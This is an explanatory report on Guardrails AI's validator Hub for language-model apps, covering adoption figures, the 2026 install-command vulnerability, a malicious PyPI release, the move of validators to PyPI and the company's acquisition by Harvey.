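Kaapi is open-source software that helps NGOs build features with language models. Project Tech4Dev's *Welcome to Kaapi* lists built-in guardrails for PII, toxicity and topic relevance, and a code change titled *Toxicity Detection validators* adds the Hub's Llama Guard and Profanity Free to Kaapi's checks. This is good evidence that outside developers worked with Hub validators, but it is unclear how many NGOs run them.

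Integrations generally make validators available to a product's customers, who may never turn them on. Guardrails AI said in November 2024 that its framework protected "millions of LLM API calls every week", but it did not name the companies involved or separate Hub validators from ones developers had written themselves.

### The private Hub in Guardrails Pro

That claim was part of the launch of Guardrails Pro, a paid service for large organisations. The service ran validators inside the customer's virtual private cloud, a private section of a cloud provider's network, and included graphics processors for the machine-learning models. One team could provide checks for every application in the company without sending text to Guardrails AI's servers.

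The service came with a Private Guardrails Hub, which started with the validators from the public catalogue and let the customer add its own and distribute them internally. Something like Sky Validator would have fit better there than in the public catalogue. A bank, for example, could share a check for the names of unannounced products without publishing those names.

Customers also got a dashboard that showed how validators performed and could send alerts when validators detected a problem. The open-source framework could already run the same public validators, so the company was selling convenience and privacy more than better checks. In the announcement, the company named no customers and didn't indicate how many organisations used the private Hub.

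### What the download figures measure

When the legal AI company Harvey bought Guardrails AI in September 2026, it reported that the framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month (Harvey, 2026), 25 times the figure from February 2024. GitHub stars grew much more slowly, from 2,800 at launch to 6,998 in June 2026, according to Snyk, and about 7,400 in October, according to the tracking site Beam.

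Automated downloads probably explain part of the gap. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to guardrails-ai* warns that its counts may include automated builds and mirrors (servers that copy PyPI's packages). A team whose build system downloads the framework 50 times a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only pip downloads. This excludes much of the mirror traffic, but automated builds are still counted because they use pip too.

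The number of people who use the framework does not measure use of the Hub, because a developer can install guardrails-ai and write every validator from scratch. Until 2026, Hub users downloaded validators from the company's private registry, so the downloads did not appear in PyPI's statistics. In May 2026 the company had 12 packages on PyPI, none of them a Hub validator.

The move to PyPI lets researchers compare downloads of individual validators, such as Toxic Language and Two Words, because Google hosts a public dataset of PyPI downloads that anyone can search by package name. The dataset doesn't cover installations from before the move, and its counts include automated downloads.

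For the earlier period, the closest substitute is download counts for two of the company's models on Hugging Face. In December 2025 the site listed about 29,700 downloads for a model that detects one kind of attack on prompts and 728 for the model behind Provenance NLI. These counts normally cover the past month. The ratio of roughly 40 to 1 suggests that use varied greatly between validators. However, downloads do not measure the number of users, because developers who chose hosted inference did not need to download the models, and an automated system could download the same one many times.

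## The 2026 security failures, the move to PyPI and the sale to Harvey

Guardrails AI had two separate security problems in May 2026. On 11 May an attacker published a malicious version of the framework on PyPI. The next day NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, listed a flaw in the Hub's install command. The company began retiring that command in the summer and moved its validators to PyPI. Harvey bought the company in September.

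### The flaw in the install command

The flaw, CVE-2026-31233, is in the post-install step of `guardrails hub install`. The command checked neither the script nor the location given for it in the manifest, so anyone who managed to publish a malicious validator on the Hub could have run code on the machine of any developer who installed it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". That seems a little high. The score is for an attack that requires no special access and no action by the victim, but this attacker had to get a validator into the Hub, where the company reviewed submissions, and a developer then had to install it. Counting only the developer's action would lower the score to 8.8, or "high", under the same formula.

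No one is known to have exploited the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) reproduces an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none". It also gives a statistical forecast of about a 0.6% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

The range of affected versions is less clear. NVD lists those up to 0.6.7, but *guardrails-ai@0.9.3*, a page on a later version by the security company Snyk, lists every version as vulnerable and gives no fix. Whoever found the flaw may not have tested anything newer than 0.6.7. Developers on later versions had no good reason to assume those versions were safe.

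A malicious validator could also have attacked the developer's machine when first used, without a post-install script, because importing a Python package runs its code. The script made the attack possible earlier, before the developer had a chance to read the package's contents.

### The malicious release of 11 May

At about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker uploaded version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai to PyPI. The malicious code was in the framework, and the published advisories do not list any compromised validators.

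The security company SafeDep compared the release with version 0.10.0 and reported 15 added lines in one file and no other changes (*Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*, 2026). On Linux, those lines downloaded a second program and ran it whenever an application imported the framework. On macOS and Windows they did nothing. Because the attack started on import, a security test that only installed the package would have missed it.

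The attacker got in with an employee's stolen GitHub token, which lets software act as that employee on the code-hosting site. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises the company's account, in which the attacker used the token to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. The workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish on PyPI.

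SafeDep had found no sign that the attacker ran the framework's usual release workflow, and it did not yet know where the publishing credentials came from. The two accounts are compatible. The attacker probably extracted the credentials through other workflows and uploaded the package directly.

Guardrails AI was one of many victims. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), which uses information from Google's open-source security team, attributes the release to a group called TeamPCP and its Mini Shai-Hulud worm. The worm steals credentials and uses them to spread to every package the victim can publish. SafeDep counted more than 170 affected packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. The other PyPI package was the official Python client for Mistral, an AI company.

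### Two hours on PyPI

Security researchers identified the malicious release within about two hours, according to the company's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) reproduces. PyPI then quarantined the project, which prevents anyone from installing it until an administrator restores or deletes it (PyPI, 2024). SafeDep's note about the quarantine gives a time of about 03:05 UTC, just over two hours after the upload, which supports the company's timing.

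There seems to be no public count of how many people installed 0.10.1. At the 250,000 downloads a month that Harvey later reported, the framework averages about 350 an hour, or 700 in two hours. Many of those would have been for older versions. PyPI (2026) studied a similar attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and found that 40–50% of installs took the latest version. The same share here would give roughly 300 downloads of the malicious release, many of them by automated systems. The real number could be quite different, because downloads vary by time of day.

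### The company's response

Guardrails AI told anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential accessible from it, and check their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they had not created. The advisory lists the release's severity as 9.6 out of 10.

The company also scheduled all Hub API keys to be cancelled at 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, about 44 hours after the upload. It did the same for keys to Snowglobe, its product for testing AI agents with simulated users. Installing a validator still required a key, so even Hub users who had never installed the malicious release needed a new key.

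Guardrails AI checked its logs and found no requests to its servers from version 0.10.1 and no evidence that anyone had extracted user data through its systems. This is somewhat reassuring about data the company held, but it is very little evidence about users' own machines, because the malware did not need to send stolen credentials through Guardrails AI. None of the four internet domains that OSV associates with the attack belongs to the company.

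A clean version, 0.10.2, came out on 4 June, according to Snyk, more than three weeks after the attack. Until then, the company recommended version 0.10.0, which developers had to install from GitHub during the quarantine. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, the official entry for the compromise, lists both versions as unaffected.

### Version 0.11.0 and the end of the private registry

With version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI started retiring the Hub's private registry and turned its validators into ordinary public packages on PyPI. For Detect PII, the Guardrails AI migration guide gives these changes:

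| Step | Old way | New way |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | `guardrails configure`, with an API key | No key needed |
| Install | `guardrails hub install hub://guardrails/detect_pii` | `pip install guardrails-ai-detect-pii` |
| Import | `from guardrails.hub import DetectPII` | `from guardrails_ai.detect_pii import DetectPII` |

The code that builds and runs the guard stays the same, because each validator keeps its registered name. A developer with three validators would have to change three install commands and three imports. The old commands and imports kept working for a transition period.

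The configure command still exists but is optional. According to Guardrails AI documentation that was online in November, it only prompts users to choose whether to turn on anonymous usage metrics. The company also deprecated `guardrails.install`, a function that let Python code install validators at runtime.

The change matters most to teams whose build systems reinstall validators each time they deploy an application. A script that still contains `guardrails hub install` should fail once the registry is gone, even if the application hasn't changed. Validators that are already installed should keep working if they run their models locally.

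Guardrails AI does not appear to have explained the move. The timing suggests a connection with the security problems in May, but there is no direct evidence of one. The company may just have wanted to stop paying for and maintaining its own servers.

### The end of hosted inference

The company ended hosted inference as part of the same change. Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* describes the service as a free preview and gives developers two alternatives: running a validator's model inside their own application, or hosting it on their own server and giving the validator that server's address.

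The page says validators run locally by default, but the migration guide tells developers who used the hosted service to set `use_local=True` when they create the validator. Following the guide is sensible because an old setting from the configure command could still turn on hosted inference.

Developers without a GPU may notice the loss, since validators such as Guardrails PII run much more slowly on a CPU. A team can rent a GPU server instead, but then it has to pay for and maintain a service it used to get for free. Neither option, however, requires sending text to Guardrails AI.

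Sources give two dates for the shutdown. The migration guide gives 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for both the registry and the hosted service. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, gives 25 August in its profile of the company. The profile is marked as last checked against company sources on 28 August.

The later date is probably correct. The guide was written before its deadline, and companies often extend deadlines, whereas the profile's date comes from a check made after both deadlines had passed. But neither page shows that the servers went offline on the date it gives.

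### Whether the move made installation safer

The move to PyPI removes the mechanism behind CVE-2026-31233. Python packages normally come as wheels, a ready-built format, and pip does not run a post-install script when it installs one. Developers also no longer need a Hub key, so there is one less credential to steal.

The move to PyPI also reduces the number of registries a developer has to trust. Hub users always got the framework from PyPI and, in the Hub's later years, got validators from the private registry, so an attacker could have reached them through either. Now both come from PyPI, which users already relied on.

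PyPI probably catches malicious packages faster than the private registry would have. Security companies scan it continuously, and reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine. In another 2026 attack, on the telnyx package, the first report arrived after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes, according to PyPI. The private registry required a key and served one company's validators, so it would have attracted much less outside scrutiny.

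But none of this would have stopped the May attack. PyPI accepted version 0.10.1 because the attacker had valid publishing credentials, and it would accept a malicious validator for the same reason. The risk may be greater in one respect, because the company now has dozens of validators on PyPI, and an attacker with credentials for all of them could publish dozens of malicious releases at once. That risk depends on how the company stores its credentials and whether each one works for only one package, neither of which it has described publicly.

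The move to PyPI also created a new opportunity for impersonation. The Hub team reviewed validators before listing them, but PyPI doesn't review packages before publication and has traditionally let anyone register an unused name, so a package whose name begins with guardrails-ai- may not come from Guardrails AI. Developers can guard against this by copying the name from the Hub's catalogue or checking the publisher on PyPI.

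Installing a validator is probably safer overall than before, mainly because the post-install script is gone. The remaining danger is a bad release from a genuine publisher. Developers can reduce this risk by pinning their dependencies, which means naming an exact version to install, and by using a "dependency cooldown", a rule that refuses any release less than a few days old. PyPI quarantined 0.10.1 after about two hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have kept it out. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

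### The sale to Harvey

Harvey announced on 9 September 2026 that it had bought Guardrails AI. Harvey sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, and its agents now do legal work that can take hours or days. It wanted the Guardrails AI team to help test and control those agents. Rajpal, her co-founder Zayd Simjee and their staff joined Harvey's product and engineering organisation.

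The companies did not disclose the price. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reports that Guardrails AI was Harvey's fourth acquisition of the year. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said he looks mainly for strong teams rather than particular products, and treats such deals as "acquihires", purchases made to hire a company's staff.

Harvey's announcement is consistent with that. It praises the framework and mentions Snowglobe, but Weinberg promises to put the team's "know-how", rather than its software, into Harvey's agents. The team was to start on Harvey's own AI projects immediately.

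The announcement does not mention the Hub or say who will maintain the open-source framework, but it also does not say that either will be discontinued. Harvey may let the team spend some time on both, perhaps because its own products use the same code, but the announcement's emphasis on immediate work for Harvey is not a good sign for the Hub.

The framework's Apache 2.0 licence protects existing users to some extent. Harvey cannot revoke the licence for versions already released, so outside developers could copy the code and continue the project under another name. They would still have to find people willing to do the work. Snyk counted no more than ten contributors to the framework in June, which suggests it relied heavily on a small group.

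### The Hub in late 2026

The Hub's website was still online in November 2026, but it had become a guide to packages that developers download from PyPI. The validators now depend less on the company because they would remain available if the Hub's servers shut down, although the owner of the PyPI account could still delete them.

It is unclear whether the catalogue still accepts new validators. By October, Guardrails AI's validator documentation covered installation from PyPI and pointed to instructions for writing custom validators, but it no longer explained how to submit one to the Hub. The company may still accept submissions another way.

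In June, shortly before the sale, Snyk rated the framework's maintenance "healthy". The project had received a commit (a saved change to the code) the previous day, and had 22 open issues and 17 proposed changes awaiting a decision. Version 0.11.0 followed that summer. It is unclear whether this pace continued after the team moved to Harvey.

Simple validators such as Two Words need little maintenance and could work for years. Those that call outside models need more. For example, if OpenAI withdraws the model that Provenance LLM uses as its default judge, developers will have to choose another unless somebody updates the package.
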